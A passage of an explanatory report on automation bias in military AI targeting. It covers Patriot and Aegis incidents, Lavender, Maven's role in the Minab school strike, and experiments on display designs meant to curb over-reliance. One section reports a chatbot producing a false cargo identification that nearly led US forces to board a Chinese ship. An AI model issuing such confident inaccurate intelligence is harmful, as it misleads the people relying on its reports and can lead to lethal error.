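No option in this dilemma was correct, so the changes were not errors. Some cadets might also have changed their minds without advice, just because the researchers asked them again, and the study had no comparison group to test this. Still, cadets who stick to their own answer when identifying an aircraft by its wing shape may be much less sure how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', which is the kind of judgement that ranking courses of action with software requires.

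### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers have mostly answered questions about AI instead of using it in experiments. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary military technologies. Each description combined nine features at random, such as the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed. This method, called a conjoint survey, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects the rating.

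On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the software shared control and 0.59 when the software was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. Officers also gave higher ratings to systems under international regulation.

Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers don't approve of every AI system, but they don't show what an officer would do when given a wrong recommendation. The pilots who received a false fire warning showed how far stated caution and behaviour can differ. The survey questions were also about technology that an army uses in a war, not about advice to a staff officer, although Lushenko expects attitudes to be similar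 at different levels of command.

Lushenko surveyed senior officers about AI in October 2023 and received nearly 100 usable responses, according to his Modern War Institute article *Trust but verify*. The following month, he gave the survey to almost 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The students trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

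The West Point cadets, by contrast, were warier of AI than civilians of about the same age. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree. Both findings could be true, since young officers in training might trust AI less than their civilian peers but more than their future commanders. If so, the military is too varied for a single figure on automation bias, even within one country.

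### From two answers to a list

The aircraft and drone tasks each had only two possible answers, like Mercado's choice between two plans, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation was left with the right answer. With a longer list, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation can still choose another wrong option.

Participants in the aircraft task had to decide whether an aircraft was hostile, but software that ranks targets has usually classified every entry as hostile already, and the operator chooses which to attack first. An operator could compare the entries carefully, reject the top one for a good reason and choose the third, without considering whether any of them was a friend or a civilian. None of these experiments tested whether people notice such a misidentification when the software doesn't prompt them to look for it.

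## What is known from combat

Most of the combat disasters that people blame on automation bias resulted from misidentified targets, and none of those experiments hid a misidentified target in a ranked list. The experiments recorded what each participant saw and chose, but the evidence from combat comes mostly from partial accounts of official inquiries and from interviews, often with people who have a stake in where the blame falls.

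### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles on radar and can shoot them down. In its semi-automatic mode, the software identifies threatening tracks and puts them in order of priority, which is close to a ranked list, and the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it.

The 2024 Georgetown brief by Kahn and colleagues describes three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

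Operators could check a track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and whether it had answered a coded radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. The software used the same data, so a missing reply could lead both to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default and warned that crews would have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. If the software misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, the crew will believe it has equally little time.

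The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission. Critics also said the training drilled operators by rote instead of exercising their judgement. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) traced the friendly-fire attacks to misclassified tracks. They also noted that Patriot had successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in fully automatic mode, with operators only monitoring it.

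Those successes were a poor guide to how far operators should trust a "hostile" label on an aircraft. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every enemy missile, and the software recognises the missile but also labels one of the aircraft hostile. It has classified 99.9% of the tracks correctly, yet half of its hostile labels are wrong. An operator who knows only the 99.9% figure will trust the label far too much.

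The evidence for automation bias is stronger in this episode than in any other from combat. People confirmed wrong identifications, and one researcher whom Kahn and colleagues quote says that the operators trusted the automation uncritically. But the operators' reasons are still an inference, because uncritical trust, obedience to a drill and fear of letting a real missile through would each have led them to fire.

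### What the *Vincennes* crew had on their screens

The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship had Aegis, which does much the same job as Patriot, but the Navy left more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors normally take part in identifying an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported it as military and descending. Unlike altitude, which is a reading, identity is a judgement that either the system or a sailor can make, depending on the settings. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, which is easier to overlook than a label that reads "civilian".

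In the shootdown, sailors seem to have misread the altitude or missed the code rather than rejected advice from Aegis, since Kahn and colleagues say that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. People often cite the shootdown as the reverse of automation bias, a case in which a crew distrusted a computer that was right. That description would fit if Aegis had displayed a civilian label and the crew had overruled it.

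The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. They had only minutes to decide about the airliner. The pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had never appeared made a similar mistake, though their expectation came from the computer. There is little evidence for the claim that algorithm aversion played a part on the *Vincennes*.

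The handful of disasters involving Patriot and Aegis can't show whether a policy that favours the machine is safer than one that favours people. That would require knowing how many aircraft each system's crews identified correctly, and how many of those were hard to identify.

### Lavender and the choice of a cutoff

Israel's Lavender software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The magazine's sources described reviews of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

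The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

If the magazine's account is right, checking that the target was male could not have caught most of the errors, because any man whom the software had wrongly scored as a militant would have passed. An operator could have concentrated fully for those 20 seconds and still approved him, so *b*, the chance of accepting wrong advice, would have been close to 100% for men.

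That does not establish whether the operators were biased. According to the magazine, commanders knew roughly how often the software was wrong, approved its use, and could change the score at which someone became a target. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring people include 500 who are not militants, and the next 10,000 include 2,000. Lowering the cutoff to include the second group raises the number of wrongly listed people from 500 to 2,500, even if the operators' habits stay the same.

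On this view, the commanders' choices explain more of the harm than the operators' deference does. An operator told to check only a target's sex is relying on the software no more than the orders require. The policy itself could still be called over-reliance on software, but commanders may have understood the error rate and accepted it. In that case, they decided how many innocent people they were willing to kill, and better-calibrated trust would not have changed that decision.

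The claim that Lavender's operators showed automation bias is an allegation, and the Israeli military disputes the facts behind it. Testing the claim would require cases in which operators approved a target despite having the time and evidence to spot an error and permission to reject the target.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources and supports work ranging from finding targets to commanding operations. The chatbot Claude, which critics blamed for some of the war's early errors, was one part of that system (Defense One, 2026).

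The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritize targets. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently. Both statements can be true if the software suggests targets and people approve them, which is how a ranked list is supposed to work. Maven's ranking method is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it resembles the weighted totals that staffs use to compare plans.

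American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, said the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The United States had been compiling lists of Iranian targets for decades.

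A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each one because many people worked at once and much of the list existed before the war. If one person took half an hour to check a target, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A large military can find that many people, but it is not publicly known whether this one did.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut the time for some processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that a human always made the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). His statement does not include how long that human spent on the decision. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

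Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that they thought the software had largely done what its programmers intended and that its users may not have been able to keep up. Being unable to keep up is a different problem from automation bias. An operator who wants to check but has no time may approve the same wrong target as one who trusts the software too much, but only the first would do better with a longer deadline.

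### "Accept, accept, accept"

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, and he could see little of why the software had flagged them.

This may have been automation bias. The attentional account predicts this sequence of early doubt, good experience and less checking. But the anecdote doesn't include how many suggestions were right, so accepting them quickly may have been sensible, particularly if someone else checked them later.

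The click also may not have authorised anything. Manson was describing the steps before a commander approves a strike, when staff locate and identify possible targets. An error at that stage does no harm if the next person catches it, but that person may assume that an experienced colleague who accepted a target looked at it closely.

Manson also says that the system's software could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Checking 5,000 targets for half an hour each would take more than 300 eight-hour shifts a day, so a staff of fixed size would have to check less thoroughly or leave most of the targets alone.

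### How the school at Minab became a target

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with officials involved in the investigation.

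People made the original mistake. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school apparently had walls and separate entrances by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

Early accounts were less consistent. In March, one person told the *Washington Post* that the military had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a later *New York Times* report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. The age of the images can't be the whole explanation, because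 images that old would date from about 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

Public evidence now suggests that Maven had a part in what happened after the site was classified as military, but does not show that Maven discovered the site or first classified it. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

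Officials involved in the investigation said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

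If the officials are right, this was closer to an omission error than a commission error, because the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Better software might not have prevented such a mistake, because it came from a wrong belief about what the software did.

The staff may also have had little to check the recommendation against. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers would normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer who saw only an outdated file would have had little reason to doubt it, though an internet search could have revealed the school.

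In March, six months before the fuller account of the investigation, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list and thought AI might have caught the error. Both accounts give the same origin for the error, but only the later one includes over-reliance on Maven. Neither officials nor Palantir are neutral witnesses, since officials might prefer to share the blame with software and Palantir would certainly prefer to avoid it.

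Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike on the school in Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them. The comparison makes it more plausible that the military could have hit the school without Maven's recommendation, but it can't show how likely that was.

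The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The team did not review the site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Reviewing 1,000 targets at half an hour each would have taken ten people 50 working hours apiece, or one person 500. Officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

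Automation bias at Minab is plausible, and people with access to the evidence say it occurred, but it has not been established because the investigation remains unpublished. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported on October 23 that the Pentagon had announced no release date. It also cited a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the November elections.

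Minab would not be a clear case of someone choosing the wrong option from a ranking, even with a full account of over-reliance. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, so planners were not choosing one target over the others. The school's presence on the list mattered most. Its priority may still have done harm by putting it among the first day's targets, when staff had the least time to check it again.

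### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information to the process and strengthened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

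These changes address what reportedly went wrong. Some staff already expected Maven to warn them about bad intelligence, and the changes give them a better reason to expect it. As with the army targeting aids, people may be less prepared for the errors that better software misses. Nobody has published figures that show whether the changes help overall.

Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, so a change that an analyst noted in an unconnected system would still be missed unless the new review could find the note or detect the change in other data.

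### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already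 in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, though he also says it is unclear from CNN's report exactly how the analyst used AI. It's plausible that the analyst trusted the chatbot too much. The analyst had at least some of the original intelligence and could presumably have compared it with the chatbot's answer. How much time the analyst had is unknown.

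The officers who prepared to board the ship received a report in a familiar format, and closer scrutiny revealed that AI had helped to produce it. People can't over-rely on a computer's advice in the usual sense if they think it is a colleague's. If the officers made a mistake, it was to trust an analyst's report before checking its sources.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. Removing a ranking or adding a second option would not have helped here, because the chatbot had not offered options. A note on the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led someone to check the identification sooner.

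### Why combat has produced no error rate

None of these episodes gives a value for *b*, and adding more would not help much, because investigators seldom learn about wrong recommendations that operators rejected. They usually learn about a wrong recommendation because someone acted on it and people died.

Suppose an inquiry finds that staff approved 20 wrong targets among 1,000 that the software recommended. That could mean very different things.

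| | 25 of the 1,000 were wrong | 200 of the 1,000 were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong targets rejected | 5 | 180 |
| Chance of accepting a wrong target (*b*) | 80% | 10% |

A count of mistaken strikes in the news doesn't show how often staff catch the software's errors. Twenty such strikes could occur because staff caught hardly any of the software's few errors, or because very poor software made 200 errors and staff stopped 180 of them.

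A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would provide part of the missing evidence. It would also have to include what was on the screen, what other information the operator could have opened, and how long the decision took. Without those details, researchers could not distinguish an operator who ignored a warning from one who never had access to it.

Someone would then have to work out which recommendations were right. This is hardest for rejected targets, because they are not bombed and there is no strike site to inspect. A military could instead have independent analysts re-examine a random sample of recommendations, regardless of what the operators decided. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain only about 25 wrong ones. If operators had accepted around half of those, the estimated acceptance rate for wrong recommendations would have a margin of error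 of about 20 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to five points would take a sample of roughly 7,700 recommendations.

The same sample would also reveal under-reliance, which combat reporting misses almost entirely. When an operator wrongly rejects a missile launcher as a target, there is no strike damage for journalists to report. If the launcher later fires, few people outside the military will learn that the software had identified it.

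Comparing civilian deaths before and after a military adopts AI can't show whether operators deferred to the software. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that civilian harm rose when the United States began using AI in its targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. That is a reason to doubt promises that AI makes strikes more precise. But harm can also rise because commanders order more strikes or accept more risk to civilians, whether or not operators defer to the software. Researchers would need a comparison group without the software to separate these explanations.

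## Interface changes tested against over-reliance

The changes to Maven after the Minab strike mostly gave staff more warnings about the intelligence behind a target. Researchers elsewhere have tested reordering the options, changing how many options people see, delaying the advice, and letting software decide easy cases on its own. Hardly any of these experiments involved soldiers, and apart from those on web search, few used a ranked list, so most conclusions drawn from them about military software are inferences.

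### Changing the order

The first option on a good list is usually also the best, so it is hard to tell whether people pick it for its position or its quality. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007, *In Google we trust*) separated the two reasons by secretly reordering Google's results. Students looked up the answers to ten questions while a camera tracked their eyes. Some saw the normal order, others saw the first two results swapped, and others saw all ten reversed. Students favoured results near the top even when their summaries were less relevant.

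Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), a largely overlapping team, published click counts from an experiment of the same design in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*. Separate judges rated the summaries in random order. The table adds up the normal and swapped pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Which result the judges thought better | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
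|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

When the judges rated the two results equally, the first still got 20 of the 24 clicks. When the second was better, the first got 15 of 24 clicks (63%), a share roughly comparable to *b*, the chance of accepting a wrong top option. The effect of position was statistically significant in both the normal and the swapped condition. But only 22 students took part across three conditions, so many of these clicks came from the same few people. On more than half of the pages, students clicked neither of the top two results.

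The students probably favored the first result partly because they didn't look further. In an earlier phase with unaltered results, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. They also had little reason to be careful, since a bad click on a search page wastes only a few seconds.

*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski) repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students and found a weaker effect. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. Relevance influenced clicks more than position did. Many of the students were studying library and information work, which may have made them better searchers. The students themselves also rated the results after each search, and may have given higher ratings to the ones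 they had picked.

Participants spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a page with the results in reverse order and 16.5 seconds on a normal one. In the American experiment, students with reversed results also looked further down the page, but they still clicked slightly less relevant results than students who saw the normal order.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports data from a service for finding short-term work. Users were about ten percentage points less likely to save a recommendation as a favourite when it was in sixteenth place than when it was in first. The service had not randomised the order, so the recommendations near the top may have been better.

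These results suggest that removing the rank numbers from a list on a military display would not be enough, because some option still has to come first. Alphabetical order would favor the same option for every operator. Shuffling the list separately for each operator would distribute the advantage among the options, but it would also discard the software's information about which option was best. The Tomahawk designers marked rank by shading instead of position, but their experiment did not test whether that made the top option less attractive.

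### Showing a set instead of one answer

Software can also show every option it rates as plausible, so that the operator sees one option when the case is clear and several when it isn't. These options are called a prediction set, and conformal prediction is a method for deciding which ones to include.

The designer first chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and collects *n* past cases with known answers. Each case gets a score, which in the simplest version is 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the right answer. A high score means that the software rated the right answer as unlikely. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as the threshold the one in position

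**(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.**

With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the software shows every option it gives a probability above 15%.

The set will then contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the software is poor, although its sets will tend to be larger. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same mix as the old ones, and an enemy who starts using decoys would break that condition. The guarantee also applies only on average. If sets contained the right answer in 95% of cases for eight common kinds of target and 50% for a ninth, equally common kind, the average would still be 90%.

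In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested such sets on 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the software's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, which varied in size. The two kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed the software's ranking.

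People given the varying sets were significantly more accurate than people given three options in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given three options. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. However, the software's first choice was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, and it was also more accurate than people given the sets at identifying types of name.

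The sets of varying size helped most when they contained a single option, which makes them less promising as a remedy for over-reliance. A single option amounts to a recommendation, and an operator has no more reason to question it than any other confident advice. Participants chose from the set about as often as it contained the right answer, for example 92% of the time for emotions. This may reflect good judgment, but the two rates could also match if people rejected the set on the wrong occasions.

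It's also unclear how a person should best use a larger set, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues. An operator who sees three routes, and knows that the right one is among them 90% of the time, can't tell whether one is much more likely to be right than the others. Showing each route's probability would answer that, but it would also bring back the ranking.

Calibrating the threshold requires past cases with known answers. A military could get these for aircraft identification by recording exercises. Cases for courses of action would be much harder to get, because commanders can disagree about which plan was best even after a battle.

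### Withholding advice that may be wrong

Software that is unsure might do less harm by giving no advice than by giving wrong advice. Designers often assume that people will then decide as they would have without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, who decided which of three treatments to give to patients with breathing failure. A patient could need any combination of the three.

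The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six more with an AI that rated the likelihood of each of three conditions. For half of the clinicians, the software hid its wrong ratings and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the AI's rating was wrong or the software would have hidden it.

| | No AI | Wrong rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
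| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment that was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to give a treatment that was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong ratings prevented the unnecessary treatments they would have caused, but clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as if they had seen those ratings. They may have taken a missing rating as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. Tiredness doesn't easily explain why only one kind of error remained high, though it could have affected the later cases.

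The experiment also tested the idea under easier conditions than it would face in practice. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong rating and only a few right ones, whereas software in actual use has to estimate which of its ratings are wrong.

Missing options could mislead a military operator in a similar way. If software leaves a missile off a list because the missile's current fuel level is unknown, the operator may assume that it can't reach the target. A label such as "fuel unknown" might help, but the ticked boxes are a reason to doubt that explaining the omission is enough.

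### Choosing before seeing the advice

If anchoring causes automation bias, people should do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the software's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to use witness statements to rate the guilt of three defendants as low, medium or high. A supposed AI rated the first two defendants correctly and the third incorrectly. Half of the participants gave each rating before they saw the AI's, and half gave it afterwards.

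The AI misjudged the third defendant. Of the participants who judged before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2% rated that defendant accurately, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's rating first. The AI was right about the other two defendants, and 35.1% of those who judged first rated both accurately, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

These figures don't show that judging first protects people, because the people who judged first had not yet seen any advice. After they saw the AI's wrong rating and could respond to it, only 43.2% were accurate, compared with 34.2% at the same step among people who saw the rating before judging. The difference was not significant.

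Only 10 of the 74 participants who judged first adopted the wrong rating, as did 15 of the other 76. Another 32 and 35, respectively, chose "medium", so the wrong advice left people undecided more often than it persuaded them. An officer choosing between two missiles has no middle option, and it is hard to say whether the undecided participants would have followed the advice if forced to choose.

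In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues used clearer evidence and a guilt scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating gave an average of 28.2, compared with 18.1 for those who had not seen it. Wrong advice had some effect even on easy cases, but the average remained well on the side of innocence.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of forcing people to think: having them judge before seeing the AI's advice, making them wait for the advice, and making them ask for it. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI was wrong, those who judged first followed it less and did better than those who saw its advice at once, although Agudo and colleagues note that no group escaped automation bias entirely. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the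 designs that reduced over-reliance most. Operators who find judging first annoying may learn to enter any answer just to see the advice.

A crew with seconds to stop a missile probably has no time for the extra step of recording its own choice before seeing the software's advice. For a staff choosing a target over several hours, the step would add little delay. The record would also provide some of the evidence missing from accounts of combat.

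### Telling people when to doubt the software

Operators may know how often software is right overall without knowing whether it is right in the current case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for handling in-flight icing, much like the one in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current diagnosis. Over 28 simulated approaches, the second group had significantly fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a response to the ice that wasn't working.

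The pilots had time to use this information because they could act, watch what the aircraft did and change course, but a missile controller cannot correct a decision after a strike. The display also has to show lower confidence when the aid is wrong, or it will make wrong advice more persuasive. In the drone experiment, "somewhat" and "highly" confident labels had no overall effect on accuracy, which is another reason not to expect too much from such displays.

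A general warning about AI error takes less work to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to sort invented tissue samples by colour. An AI's advice was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten samples. Those who had read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read neither statement misclassified 29%. The only significant difference was between students who had read the 20% warning and those who had read neither statement, and it appeared only in the second half of the task. The information made no apparent difference when the AI was right.

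The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than either other group's estimate, but they still followed its mistakes most often. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulation, they seem to have known roughly how reliable the aid was without acting on that knowledge.

A less specific warning about AI errors also helped in a second experiment. But in a third, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI. The AI's errors were easy to see and always occurred on the same kind of sample. A warning might help less when errors are subtle or occur across many kinds of samples.

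### Giving evidence instead of advice

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that software should stop recommending answers. In his design, called evaluative AI, the person names the options worth considering and the software lists the evidence for and against each. For example, a convoy planner might see that the northern route is shortest and that a patrol reported a damaged bridge on it, but would get no recommendation on whether to take it.

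Miller's design addresses a weakness in the ranked list of diagnoses that Spitzer and colleagues tested, where the comments gave reasons for the first entry and against the rest. It might also have helped the pilots in Layton's experiment, who found a fault in the western route but never looked for one in the computer's route, because it would have shown them the case against both.

In 2024, Le, Miller and colleagues compared showing people evidence with giving them a recommendation. People who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the software when it was wrong, but they were also slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

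Other results are less favourable. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people made slightly worse choices without a recommendation, although the software did not present its information as arguments for and against. Vicente and Matute also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

The evidence can also be incomplete. If the software has no access to the patrol's report, neither the case for the northern route nor the case against it will mention the bridge. Two-sided evidence could then make the operator more confident, because it looks as though someone has already considered the objections.

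### Accountability and training

Changing what people are accountable for may matter more than changing the display. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's accountability experiment (2000), students who were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors than the others. Checking takes time, so people who are accountable mainly for speed have less reason to do it. A headquarters that counts how many targets its staff process in a day may therefore discourage the checking that its rules require.

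Similar attempts with airline pilots had no significant effect, perhaps because the pilots could not be made to feel more accountable than they already did. Holding people accountable also requires others to spend time reviewing their decisions.

Training has not eliminated the errors either, as Skitka's experiment with students and the study of Pakistani doctors showed. An army that relies on training should test people afterwards by giving them wrong advice, because a quiz on the definition of automation bias would not show whether their behaviour had changed.

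### Leaving only the uncertain cases to people

Most of these remedies try to make people rely on software less, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people relied on it too little. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web.

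Suppose the AI gives a probability of *x* that a statement is true. If its probabilities are well calibrated and it always picks the likelier answer, it will be right with probability

**max(*x*, 1 − *x*).**

Accuracy improves when the software decides alone in cases where it is right more often than people who see its estimate. This was true when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%. People did better between those values. When the estimate was 50%, for instance, they were right 62% of the time.

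People gave the AI's advice too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own information too much and hardly at all because they distrusted the AI's. For example, 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. Yet they also put less effort into a statement when the AI's estimate was certain, as the attentional account of automation bias predicts. They spent about 40% less time on it than when the estimate was 50%.

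A second stage with new participants compared five ways of dividing the work. In the table, statements that the software decided alone are counted as taking no human time.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, who see one of three rounded estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
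| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Letting the software decide the cases where its confidence was high improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people every estimate, and cut human time by more than half. Showing people the software's estimate on the remaining cases added almost nothing. The three rounded estimates worked as well as exact ones, which suggests a confidence display can be simple.

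People's contribution may also shrink as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best policy would still leave some statements to people but barely beat full automation.

The obvious objection is that this policy is ill suited to lethal decisions because nobody would review the software's confident mistakes. A human check is supposed to catch cases such as a building that the software confidently mistakes for a barracks. At the upper cutoff of 69%, the software would decide alone even though it would be wrong about 31% of the time.

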